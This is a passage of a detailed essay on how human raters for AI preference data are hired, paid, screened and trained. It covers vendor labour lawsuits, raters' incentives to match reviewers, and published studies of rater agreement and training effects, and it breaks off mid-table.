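Former workers have sued several vendors, mainly over whether the workers were employees or independent contractors. In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and other protections that contractors lack. The workers say companies should have paid them for hours that included training.

Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. In *AI Taskers and Trainers*, Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, lists unpaid training time among the allegations. McKinney also alleged that the company cut workers' pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by King & Siegel, another firm that represents employees.

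Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case, of which up to about $4.2 million would go to lawyers' fees. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026, but Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by November 17.

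A settlement before trial leaves the claim about training time unproven. It also says nothing about how good the training was.

Clarkson Law Firm brought a similar case against Surge AI, another large vendor, on May 20, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) names Meta and OpenAI among the clients whose projects the raters worked on. Clarkson alleges that Surge required workers to train and familiarize themselves with projects without pay. Dzieza, in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, says the complaint covers the "copious training and testing" workers had to complete before starting a project. Clarkson's page on the two cases gives no outcome for this one.

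If the allegation is true, Surge's raters had a lot of preparation, so the case is weak evidence that vendors skip training. But the complaint, as these reports describe it, doesn't separate hours of instruction from hours of testing, and the tests may only have screened the raters rather than trained them.

In Texas, the plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor* allege that Mercor wrongly treated lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, watched their screens and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration. On November 12, 2026, the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but the text of the ruling was not public by November 16, according to Infobae.

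Scale AI has faced other complaints. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that another former worker sued the company on May 9, 2025, the day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into it. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four European countries that Outlier monitors its freelancers illegally.

Scale rejected noyb's claims as unfounded. The company says in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that workers know their pay rates before they accept a task. It adds that only certain projects record time and screen activity, and that workers agree to the recording and start it themselves.

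The dispute over employment status could affect how vendors train raters. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the worker is free from its control and direction. Detailed instructions and constant correction look a lot like control, so a vendor that wants to keep its raters as contractors may have a legal reason to train them less closely. None of these sources reports a vendor doing so.

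### How raters could learn to guess the reviewer's answer

Projects often judge a rater's work by comparing it with a reviewer's, which gives a rater who wants to keep the job a reason to guess which answer the reviewer will choose. Usually the rater also thinks that answer is better. When the rater prefers a different answer, they have to choose between giving an honest label and getting a good score.

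Suppose a rater must match a reviewer on at least 80% of her labels to keep her job. She labels 100 comparisons and expects the reviewer to share her view on 80 of them. On the other 20, she thinks the shorter answer is better but suspects that the reviewer likes long ones. If she labels honestly, she matches the reviewer on 68 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, or 74% overall. If she picks the longer answer on all 20, she matches the reviewer on 14 of them, and her agreement rises to 82%.

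The guess also gives the developer ten fewer correct labels if the shorter answer was right in 15 of those 20 comparisons, or ten more if the longer answer was right in 15. Her score rises by the same eight points either way.

Time limits strengthen the incentive. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that an on-screen timer ran during tasks. Those who needed longer could abandon the task or continue for lower pay, and on some projects they earned nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. A rater with five minutes left and a claim that would take fifteen to check may well choose the kind of answer reviewers have accepted before. OpenAI's raters seem to have taken a similar shortcut in 2019, when they rewarded copied sentences.

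The threat of removal adds to the pressure. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Chris told Dzieza that when colleagues mentioned in the project's chat that they had gone over the target time, they would be gone the next day.

The reviewer may also be guessing what the client wants. Dzieza describes a chain of workers in which some write the criteria for a good answer, others grade those criteria, and others use them to grade a chatbot's answers. The workers usually don't know which company the data is for. If reviewers also depend on the approval of the next person in the chain, a mistaken guess could spread among them even if it didn't come from the client.

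Written explanations like those in Mercor's template would expose some guesses, because a rater who guesses has to invent a reason for her choice. After a few rounds of feedback, though, she would know which reasons reviewers accept.

The interviews show workers changing their behavior to suit what the company monitors. Chris switched off the tracking software while he read instructions, to appear faster, and worked unpaid when he went over the target time. The retail expert, whose time per task had more than halved, asked chatbots to help with her prompts, which data companies forbid. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent this kind of cheating. None of the vendors' pages, lawsuits or interviews measures how often raters choose an answer they think is worse in order to match a reviewer.

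Both of these workers were responding to time limits, which come up in the interviews far more often than low agreement as a reason for losing work. Some raters probably respond to agreement scores in the same way, but this would be hard to detect because a rater who guesses the reviewer's answer leaves the same record as one who agrees with it.

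## Comparisons between groups of raters in real labeling projects

Some projects have compared two groups of raters, or the same raters at different times. These projects did not assign raters to groups at random, so the groups usually differ in more than their training. For example, a project may have hired different kinds of people for each group or given one group easier items.

### Screened and unscreened raters at OpenAI

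For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors as the first. These "held-out" raters took no screening test and produced none of the training data. OpenAI wanted to know whether people outside the original group would also like the tuned models. Ouyang and colleagues report that both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

The held-out raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened raters 72.6%. Correcting for chance agreement gives 0.55 and 0.45. The paper gives margins of error of 1.3 and 1.5 points for the raw percentages. Even if these are single standard errors, the 4.7-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so it's probably not just sampling noise.

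This comparison is better evidence about screening than about training. In their account of data collection, Ouyang and colleagues specify only one difference in preparation between the two groups, the screening test. They don't say whether the held-out raters went through onboarding. If both groups had the same onboarding, the comparison can't show any effect of training. If only the screened group had it, training and screening together failed to produce higher agreement, but their effects can't be separated.

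OpenAI's screening test didn't require raters to agree with each other. People who are good at spotting sensitive content may each notice different problems. Two raters who each match the researchers on 75% of two-way choices could match each other on as few as 50%, if they disagree with the researchers on different items.

The main confounder is what each group labeled. Since the held-out raters produced no training data, they presumably worked on evaluations, which included answers from models as different as GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Most of the training comparisons came from models that OpenAI tuned only on written demonstrations, so the answers may have been closer in quality. If the 72.6% comes from those comparisons, the screened raters had the harder task. OpenAI also gave raters different priorities for training and evaluation.

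OpenAI also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of raters whose data it hadn't been trained on. It split its raters into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating which group was left out. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of left-out raters 69.6%. All five groups seem to have come from the screened team, so this was not a test on untrained people.

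The drop is small. The models were 22.4 points better than chance at predicting raters whose data they were trained on and 19.6 points better for new raters, so most of what they learned was common to the team. They were only about three points worse at predicting a new rater than another screened rater would have been.

But raters might share a preference because most people have it, or because they all read the same guidelines and asked the same researchers for advice. Testing the reward models on people who had never seen the guidelines would help distinguish these explanations.

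### High agreement and uncertain accuracy

In another project, screening was associated with much higher agreement. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries reliably, starting with 200 experienced ones. Each worker read definitions and examples of six qualities of a good summary, restated the instructions in their own words, and then rated three summaries. The researchers compared these ratings with their own.

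Of the 200, 26 passed and 62 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. The 26 were offered ten longer assignments, and 12 completed them. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 raters.

The test sorted 200 workers who had all received the same instruction beforehand. Eight of the 12 then did a new task, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The researchers gave the same task to workers who hadn't gone through the selection process and to eight people from CloudResearch, a service that recruits reliable raters. The table also includes a statistical filter that kept only the unselected workers whose answers looked most reliable.

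| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the researchers | 0.534 | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| CloudResearch | 0.513 | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| Unselected, after the filter (lowest threshold) | 0.380 | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| Unselected, before the filter | 0.080 | — | — |
| GPT-4 | — | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

Practice may explain part of the difference in alpha between the unselected workers (0.080) and the selected raters (0.534). The unselected workers completed only about two assignments each, while the selected raters completed 30, which gave them more time to settle on what a score of 3 means. The CloudResearch raters reached almost the same alpha as the selected raters without the project's qualification lesson, which suggests that careful recruitment can produce most of this agreement.

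To check correctness, Zhang and colleagues compared the groups with experts on 50 randomly chosen questions. The selected raters' scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that the raters need "further training in correctness", but in the results section they write that the intervals are too wide to support any conclusion about how the crowd raters compare with experts.

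Those intervals are strangely wide. With 50 independent questions, a correlation of 0.03 would normally have an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, but the published one is closer to what ten questions would give. The narrower interval would have shown clearly that the selected raters fell short of GPT-4, but with the published one we can only say that they may have.

In one published example, the selected raters and the CloudResearch raters appear to have made the same mistake. The reference summary is about how rarely a chief executive avoids the press, and the other summary reads "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters were asked whether the information in the other summary also appears in the reference. Both groups gave a median score of 5, meaning complete coverage, while the experts and GPT-4 gave it a 1.

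Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other people do. When three researchers from outside the project did the ten longer assignments, their agreement (alpha) was 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the 12 crowd workers who finished. Raters used a ten-point scale to judge how well a summary captured the most important information, which is a matter of opinion.

### What a low-agreement rater is worth

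In its summary project, OpenAI tried leaving out labels from raters who agreed less often. Stiennon and colleagues report that this "did not help" the reward model but give no figures. They also tried leaving out labels given with low confidence. Those labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but it was still better to include them.

Most comparisons had only one label, so removing a rater also removed the comparisons that person had judged. Since a reward model can learn from labels with many scattered mistakes, deleting those labels may hurt the model more than it helps.

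OpenAI had also fired its weakest raters by then, so there may have been no one left worth removing. The test itself may have been biased against removal, because the researchers judged reward models by how well they predicted raters' choices. If low-agreement raters supplied some of the test labels, a model trained without their data would be at a disadvantage, even if it had learned a better standard.

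Low agreement with the researchers may not have meant poor work. A rater who happened to get more of the close comparisons would score lower, and scores based on few items are noisy. A rater who would match the researchers 77% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 69% to 85% on 100 comparisons.

Pooling three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This shows another limit of scoring raters individually, because a rater's value to a panel also depends on whether the other members make the same mistakes.

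Training that makes raters more alike could raise each person's agreement with the researchers while making a panel of them less useful. In a panel of three, for example, two raters might each match the researchers on 72% of items, with independent mismatches. If the third always votes with the first, the majority vote is the same as the first rater's vote, so it also matches the researchers 72% of the time. If the third instead votes independently, the majority's agreement rises to 78%, even though that rater matches the researchers on only 65% of items.

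OpenAI usually bought only one label per comparison, because labeling one comparison three times cost as much as labeling three different comparisons once.

Agreement is still useful for finding people who aren't doing the work. In Zhang and colleagues' project, one person who had passed the qualification test agreed with the others much less than the others agreed with each other. According to timing records, this person had usually submitted the scores in less time than it takes to read the article. Agreement is a much weaker guide when every rater is trying and the comparisons are close.

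### Baichuan's employees and outside raters

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters on preference labels like those used to train a reward model. Several of the researchers worked at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. One group consisted of highly educated internal raters who had completed several rounds of specialized training, and the other consisted of people the company hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers, on subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair a tie.

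The internal and outside raters gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs. They chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth recording. When both groups chose a winner, the paper's figures imply that they chose the same one about 92% of the time.

This comparison doesn't show which group was right more often. Baichuan also collected judgments from an AI judge based mainly on GPT-4, which matched the internal raters 64% of the time and the outside raters 44%. Those percentages come from 85 examples that a company team picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them, so they don't measure the groups' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

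The paper's main text reports that outside human raters matched the experts about 70% of the time and that this "dropped" to about 64% for the AI. The comparison is misleading because the 70% comes from all 209 pairs and the 64% from only the disputed ones. An AI judge as good as the outside raters could easily score lower on pairs chosen for being contentious.

The 20-point gap between the two human groups is 17 of the 85 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the internal raters more often, but it may have shared their biases. If both preferred long worked solutions, for example, they would agree on a long solution with an arithmetic mistake. GPT-4's high correlation with experts in Zhang and colleagues' project is a reason to take its judgments seriously, but comparing the content of two short summaries is a different task from checking mathematics.

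Even if the internal raters were more accurate, training would be only one possible reason. They were highly educated, which could help with logic and mathematics even without training. They may also have had a better idea of what the company wanted from its model. The outside raters may have had less time for each pair or less motivation. Baichuan could have separated the effect of training from these other explanations by giving half of the outside raters the same training and comparing them with the other half.

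### The same raters at the beginning and end

Following the same people over time avoids most of these differences. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 raters: five psychologists, five communication experts, five teachers, five parents and five adolescents. The raters labeled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the intentions behind them and their likely consequences.

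Each rater labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. Every dialogue had one rater from each group, so the repeated set contained 150 dialogues with five raters each. Everyone attended a lesson on social influence and the definitions before the first round, and a question session after it in which none of the dialogues were discussed.

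The first round therefore doesn't show how untrained people label. The study measures what practice and a question session added to an initial lesson, but without a comparison group it can't separate their effects. Some raters may also have remembered the dialogues.

On average, raters kept about 65% of their original labels for each technique, although the total number of labels hardly changed. For "liking", a vague category, they kept 41%. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts, and fell slightly among everyone else.

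On a questionnaire, raters judged their own competence to be higher, and they were more certain of their labels. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue compared with 6.6 in the first round. On a separate workload questionnaire, however, they rated their performance lower and the work as more demanding. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learning had made the raters more aware of their mistakes. This is plausible, but fatigue after a month of labeling could produce the same answers.

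The researchers then checked whether the later labels were more useful for teaching a model. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 30 labeled dialogues as examples and asked it to identify techniques in the dialogues from the middle weeks. The score was the number of techniques that both the model and the raters named, divided by the number that either named. If the raters named two techniques, flattery and labeling, but the model named only flattery, the score would be 0.5.

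With 30 examples, the score rose from 0.521 using first-round labels to 0.536 using last-round labels. With three examples, the scores were almost the same. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on last-round labels instead of first-round labels gave a similarly small gain, from 0.268 to 0.275. For these results, a technique counted as present if at least three of the five raters had marked it. When two were enough, the researchers found no clear difference between the rounds.

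The small gain doesn't show that the later labels were more accurate, because the same 25 people also made the test labels. They made the first-round labels before the question session, and the last-round and test labels after it. If the session had taught everyone a mistaken definition, that alone would make the last-round labels match the test labels better. Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold labels and suggest adding less subjective tasks so that future studies can measure competence against an outside standard.

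Adding a new rater can make the habits that experienced raters share easier to see. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all agreed on whether a text was stigmatizing in 62% of cases. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and three-way agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 67% of texts as stigmatizing, while the other two marked 30% and 25%.

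With rates that far apart, all three could have said yes on at most 25% of texts and no on at most 33%, so they could have agreed on at most 58%, even if they had ranked the texts identically from least to most stigmatizing. Training could have closed this gap by raising the newcomer's threshold, but the two returning raters might equally have been missing stigma that the newcomer noticed. The comparison involves only one new person, and the drop in agreement can't show who was right.

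### Training across 96 studies

The best evidence linking training to agreement across many projects is older and comes from other kinds of labeling. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies. The tasks in these studies included deciding which sense of a word a writer had used and transcribing pronunciation or features of speech such as intonation.

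Bayerl and Paul identified seven factors that influenced the reported percentages, including whether raters were trained and how intensively. They counted training of two days or more as intensive and training of a day or less as light. When a paper gave no duration, they relied on phrases such as "well-trained annotators", so a team's choice of words could affect how they classified its training.

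The studies differed in much more than training. A team that can spend weeks preparing its raters probably also has the resources to test its categories and drop the ones that confuse people. Training and better categories would both raise agreement, so in a comparison across projects, the effect of the categories can easily look like an effect of training. The seven factors included the number of categories, the number of raters, and the team's reason for measuring agreement, such as defending a new labeling scheme or investigating why raters disagree.

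The tasks also differed from most preference labeling. Raters can choose from a dictionary's fixed list of senses or replay a recording to check a sound, but two people who prefer different answers to a question about grief have nothing comparable to consult. Bayerl and Paul treat agreement as a sign that labels are trustworthy, but they measured only agreement, so their results can't show whether the trained raters were right more often.

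## Controlled experiments on training people to judge text

Random assignment would remove most of the problems with these comparisons. A project could randomly assign half of its new raters to get the full training and the other half to get only the guidelines, then show everyone pairs of answers where the better one is known. If one group was right much more often, the training would be the likely reason, since chance decided who got it.

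Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onward found no experiment like this. One was for randomized experiments on annotator training and the accuracy of preference judgments for RLHF, and the other was for controlled studies of how training affects accuracy when people compare language models' outputs. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because the searches didn't cover earlier work or papers that appeared only in journals, and a company that tested its own training might not publish the result.

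*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studies a task close to the relevant one but does not test training. Its subject is choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. Preference raters missed such swaps, and reward models learned from the unstable labels with no visible change on standard evaluation measures. A developer that judged its rater training by those measures could therefore miss a real improvement or decline in the labels.

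The experiments that do test training, or something like it, use other tasks. Participants guessed whether a machine wrote a passage, compared routes in a simple game, or compared videos of a self-driving car.

### A few minutes of practice at spotting GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three short lessons for teaching Mechanical Turk workers to tell GPT-3's writing from people's. The researchers knew where each passage came from, so they could score every answer. They drew partly on crowdsourcing research, including a 2015 comparison by Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert of strategies for getting good data from Mechanical Turk workers.

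Each worker read five passages of a single type (stories, local news or recipes) and rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Each lesson had 390 workers, 130 for each type of text.

- **Written instructions** pointed workers toward repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- **Practice passages** gave workers three texts to guess. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation.
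- **Side-by-side practice** put each of those texts next to one from the other source, written from the same prompt. Workers guessed which one the machine wrote, then saw the same explanations.

The practice passages added 50 cents to the pay, and the side-by-side version added a dollar. At the researchers' estimated rate of $10 an hour, those amounts equal about three and six minutes of extra work, respectively.

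| Lesson | Accuracy | Machine text recognized | Human text recognized | Ratings of "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% | 39% | 65% | 49% |
| Practice passages | 55% | 50% | 61% | 65% |
| Side-by-side practice | 53% | 50% | 55% | 53% |

The percentages are averages over the three types of text. Those for human text can be approximated from the other published figures because people wrote half of the passages.

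Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant gain, and only when the researchers pooled all three types of text. The gain was 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that the story examples may have helped workers drop the idea that machines can't be creative.

The reported effect size is 0.25, meaning that the gain was a quarter of the standard deviation of individual scores. This figure may understate how well the lesson worked. Scores from guessing on five passages have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so luck could account for nearly all of the spread between workers. If everyone in a group were equally skilled, the same gain on a 50-passage test would give an effect size of nearly 0.8. The gain in percentage points is easier to interpret, and it was still small.

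Part of the change occurred because both kinds of practice made workers more likely to answer "machine". Untrained workers called about two-thirds of the passages human. After side-by-side practice, workers correctly identified 14 percentage points more of the machine text but 9 points less of the human text. After the practice passages, accuracy on human text fell by only about 3 points, so those workers had probably also learned something about the texts.

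They also became much more confident. The share of "definitely" ratings rose by about 15 points, three times as much as accuracy. Training that raises confidence faster than accuracy would let more wrong labels through in a preference project that uses raters' confidence to select labels, as OpenAI did when it chose between reward models in 2020.

Higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy. Agreement was highest among workers who judged stories after reading the written instructions, with an alpha of 0.11, but they were right only 50% of the time. Workers who judged stories after the practice passages had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57% of the time. All of these alphas are close to zero, so the differences between them may be noise.

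The experiment also isn't a fully randomized trial, because the untrained workers came from the paper's own earlier study, and Clark and colleagues don't say that they assigned people to lessons at random. Across both studies, they rejected 18.6% of participants for reasons such as vague or copied explanations. If a lesson affected whom they rejected, the remaining groups differed in more than their training.

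That problem was severe in a fourth lesson, which asked workers to rewrite machine text to sound more human. Fewer than 30% stayed to the end, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work, so they dropped the lesson. Results from the few remaining workers could not have separated the lesson's effect from the effect of losing everyone else.

The most relevant finding for preference labeling may be that workers shifted their attention from form to content. In a sample of their explanations, comments about content rose from 25% to 50% after the practice passages, while comments about form fell from 47% to 33%. The same shift would be useful in raters who are swayed by elegant prose. It did little for accuracy here, perhaps because the content of GPT-3's passages seldom revealed that a machine had written them. In the sunlight comparison, the content determines which answer is better,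 so the shift could help more.

### Detection studies since GPT-3

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, still cites the 55% figure to show how far training can raise accuracy. But that figure comes from a few minutes' practice with a 2020 model, and later work suggests that readers' backgrounds can matter far more than such brief training.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that when five such people judged whether articles were written by a human or an AI, their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300. They had received no special training or feedback. People without this experience did about as well as chance. The five may have learned what to look for through long use of the tools, or people with a good ear for prose may use them differently. The comparison can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned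 the five to use ChatGPT, but it does show that people can exceed 55% accuracy.

Professional experience with text doesn't guarantee skill at telling AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

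Repetition alone may improve people's judgment very little. *TURING* (2026) found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2% among people identifying AI-generated texts, which the paper calls practically negligible. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the study's texts, clearly above the human judges, so the texts contained clues that people missed.

Longer instruction has worked better on images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, 2026) reports causal evidence that brief, structured training helps people tell real images from AI-generated ones. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), US intelligence analysts spent 30 minutes studying telltale signs in 7 real and 50 AI-generated images. Before the training, they were right 73% of the time, about the same as the general public.

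This is encouraging for faults that a trainer can point to, such as a dead link or a sentence that contradicts the source. It is less informative about errors that only a reader with the right knowledge would recognize, because a half-hour lesson can't cover the facts behind every prompt a rater might see.

### Teaching people which path to prefer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments that collected actual preference labels, though participants compared paths in a game, not text. They controlled a van on a grid, where they lost points for moving, earned a few for collecting coins, and earned 50 for reaching the destination.

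In an invented example, two three-move paths start five moves from the destination. Each move subtracts one point and each coin adds one. Path A collects two coins but ends eight moves from the destination, while Path B collects none and ends two moves away.

| | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 |
| Path B | −3 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |

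A person who looks only at the score so far prefers A, and one who thinks ahead prefers B, though both understand the game. An RLHF algorithm has to assume that people use one of these rules, and it can learn the wrong preferences if they don't use the one it assumes. For example, if people choose B because it is closer to the destination, an algorithm that assumes they count only the points so far may infer that they dislike coins.

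RLHF researchers usually assume that people judge a path by the points it has earned so far, called its partial return. The formula is the same as for a reward model, with a path's points in place of an answer's score. The main alternative is regret, which measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play. When nothing in the game is random, regret ranks these paths in the same order as each path's best possible final score.

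Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could teach people to use one rule or the other. People in the trained groups first learned to calculate the relevant number, with feedback on their answers. They then labeled six practice pairs without guidance, saw a worked example of the rule, and labeled six more with feedback and explanations. Next, they were warned against certain ways of choosing, such as guessing which van might score more later, and labeled a final six with feedback. The real task was to label 50 new pairs without feedback.

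This is close to the onboarding that OpenAI described in 2020, which also combined a rule, practice and reasons. Here, however, a short formula determined the answer to every practice pair.

The researchers also showed people the relevant number beside each path, without telling them to use it. In a third experiment, they gave the training in the van game and then collected labels in a game set in space. The table shows what share of labels matched the rule and how the labels affected the reward function that an algorithm learned from them.

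| What the researchers did | Rule | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Trained, same game | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Trained, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Trained, new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
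| Trained, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |

Some of these effects are large, but the training experiments had only ten people in each group. The significance tests treat the labels as independent observations, although each person supplied about 50 of them, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also replaced people who failed comprehension or attention checks.

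The groups also answered different questions, which might have changed some people's answers even without training. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the group that learned the score-so-far rule saw "which path has the highest score so far?" In a separate experiment with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the wording, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes". This also moved labels significantly toward the score-so-far rule, but the effect was fairly small, so wording probably explains only part of the training result.

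Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question the researchers wrote to steer people toward one rule significantly moved their labels toward another. A team that revises its guidelines might also shift labels in a direction it didn't intend.

People also followed a rule without fully agreeing with it. The group trained on the rule that the path with the higher score so far is better rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The group trained on regret rated its own rule 6.3 on average. Training therefore made people's labels look like the score-so-far rule even though many of them had reservations about it, and a developer who saw only the labels would not know about those reservations.

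Better conformity didn't always lead to a better reward function. The group trained on score so far matched its rule far more often than the control group, but an algorithm that assumed the same rule learned less well from its labels. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which different reward functions fit the labels equally well. In the new game, training on regret didn't change conformity but did improve the learned reward function. The paper concludes that all the training led to better reward functions, but its own table of results contradicts this.

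The regret rule may have failed to carry over to the new game because people were tired. Those who learned it found it harder to focus than those who learned the simpler rule, and rated themselves worse at working out the number. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already matched the regret rule 73% of the time. Language-model raters face a similar change when they learn guidelines on one kind of prompt and then work on another, and their task is harder because they can't calculate the answer.

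### One video about the car

In training, raters also learn something about the system they are judging. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether this information changes people's preferences. They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch neither video.

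Participants then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. None of the pairs had a correct answer, and the participants got no feedback.

People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that, if there are no ties, a random person who saw the crashes would have a more cautious average than a random person who saw the good driving about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

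Excluding participants and answers weakened the protection that random assignment gives this result. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to leave 46 in each group. They then analyzed only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Seeing a video of a crash could affect which answers people feel sure about, so the remaining answers may not be comparable between the groups.

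The shift toward caution could help or hurt, depending on how well the car drives after training. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a road along a cliff. A skilled driver should take it because it is shorter, but a driver who sometimes swerves should take the longer road inland. A rater who wrongly assumes perfect driving will reward the cliff road, and the trained car may drive off the cliff.

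They tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs, where an agent made random moves at a fixed rate and artificial raters assumed some rate when they labeled its paths. When half of the agent's moves were random, raters who assumed the correct rate produced an agent with an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed no random moves. When none of its moves were random, raters who assumed the correct rate produced a score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who assumed half were random.

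However, incorrect beliefs sometimes led to better results. When 10% of the moves were random, raters who wrongly assumed perfect play produced a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who assumed correctly.

Dandekar and colleagues consider calibration truthful when raters see a representative sample of the system's behavior, and manipulative when the selection hides its failures, which steers the labels toward whatever the developer wants. For language models, truthful calibration might resemble Anthropic's warning that its model often invented web links. Such a warning could make raters more accurate if they checked the links, but the driving experiment can't show this because it had no wrong answers for raters to catch.

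### When following a rule makes labels more accurate

Both experiments shifted people's preferences in a chosen direction. Whether that makes labels more accurate depends on how often that direction is right.

Suppose a rule picks the better answer in a share c of pairs, and a rater follows the rule in a share f of them. If the rater is no more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong, accuracy has the same form as the earlier formula for agreement:

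accuracy = fc + (1 − f)(1 − c)

Raising f therefore changes accuracy by:

change in accuracy = change in f × (2c − 1)

In the van game, training on score so far raised agreement with the rule by 21.8 points. If a text project achieved the same increase with a rule that was right in 90% of pairs, accuracy would rise by about 17 points. With a rule that was right in half of pairs, accuracy would not change, and with one that was right in 30%, it would fall by about 9 points. Agreement with the rule would rise equally in all three projects, even though accuracy would rise in only one.

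Real raters may resist a rule most where it is plainly wrong, which would limit the damage. But people followed the score-so-far rule while only half agreeing with it, which is a reason not to count on such resistance.

When a rule defines the right answer, conforming to the rule is the same as being accurate. "Which path has the highest score so far?" can be answered by arithmetic, so a label that follows the rule is correct, whatever the rater thinks of the path. Similarly, a label that follows a developer's policy is correct when raters stand in for the policy's designers.

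The case is different when raters supply evidence about something the developer doesn't control. Coyne places DeepMind's Sparrow project in this category because reporting a broken rule looks like detecting an objective fact. Training could help raters recognize forbidden financial advice. But if it taught them that any mention of money counts as such advice, their reports would become less accurate even as they followed their training more closely.

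### Pairs with a known better answer

A project can measure raters' accuracy directly by building pairs of answers in which one is objectively better. LLMBar, a 2023 test set designed for automatic judges, consists of pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other may look more appealing but doesn't. Human raters can take the same kind of test.

Researchers can build such pairs by taking a correct answer and changing one fact, as in the sunlight comparison. They can also use two solutions to a math problem, only one of which reaches the right result, or two programs, only one of which runs correctly. Another option is to use instructions that anyone can check, such as a word limit or a required first letter. The reference answer then depends on a calculation, a test or a count rather than the researchers' taste.

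The researchers can take the test too, which would supply the quantities missing from OpenAI's agreement figures. Suppose they get 92 of 100 pairs right. Before training, a rater gets 78 right and misses 5 of the 8 pairs the researchers missed. After training, on a second, equally hard set, the researchers again miss 8 pairs, while the rater gets 84 right and misses 7 of those 8.

| | Before training | After training |
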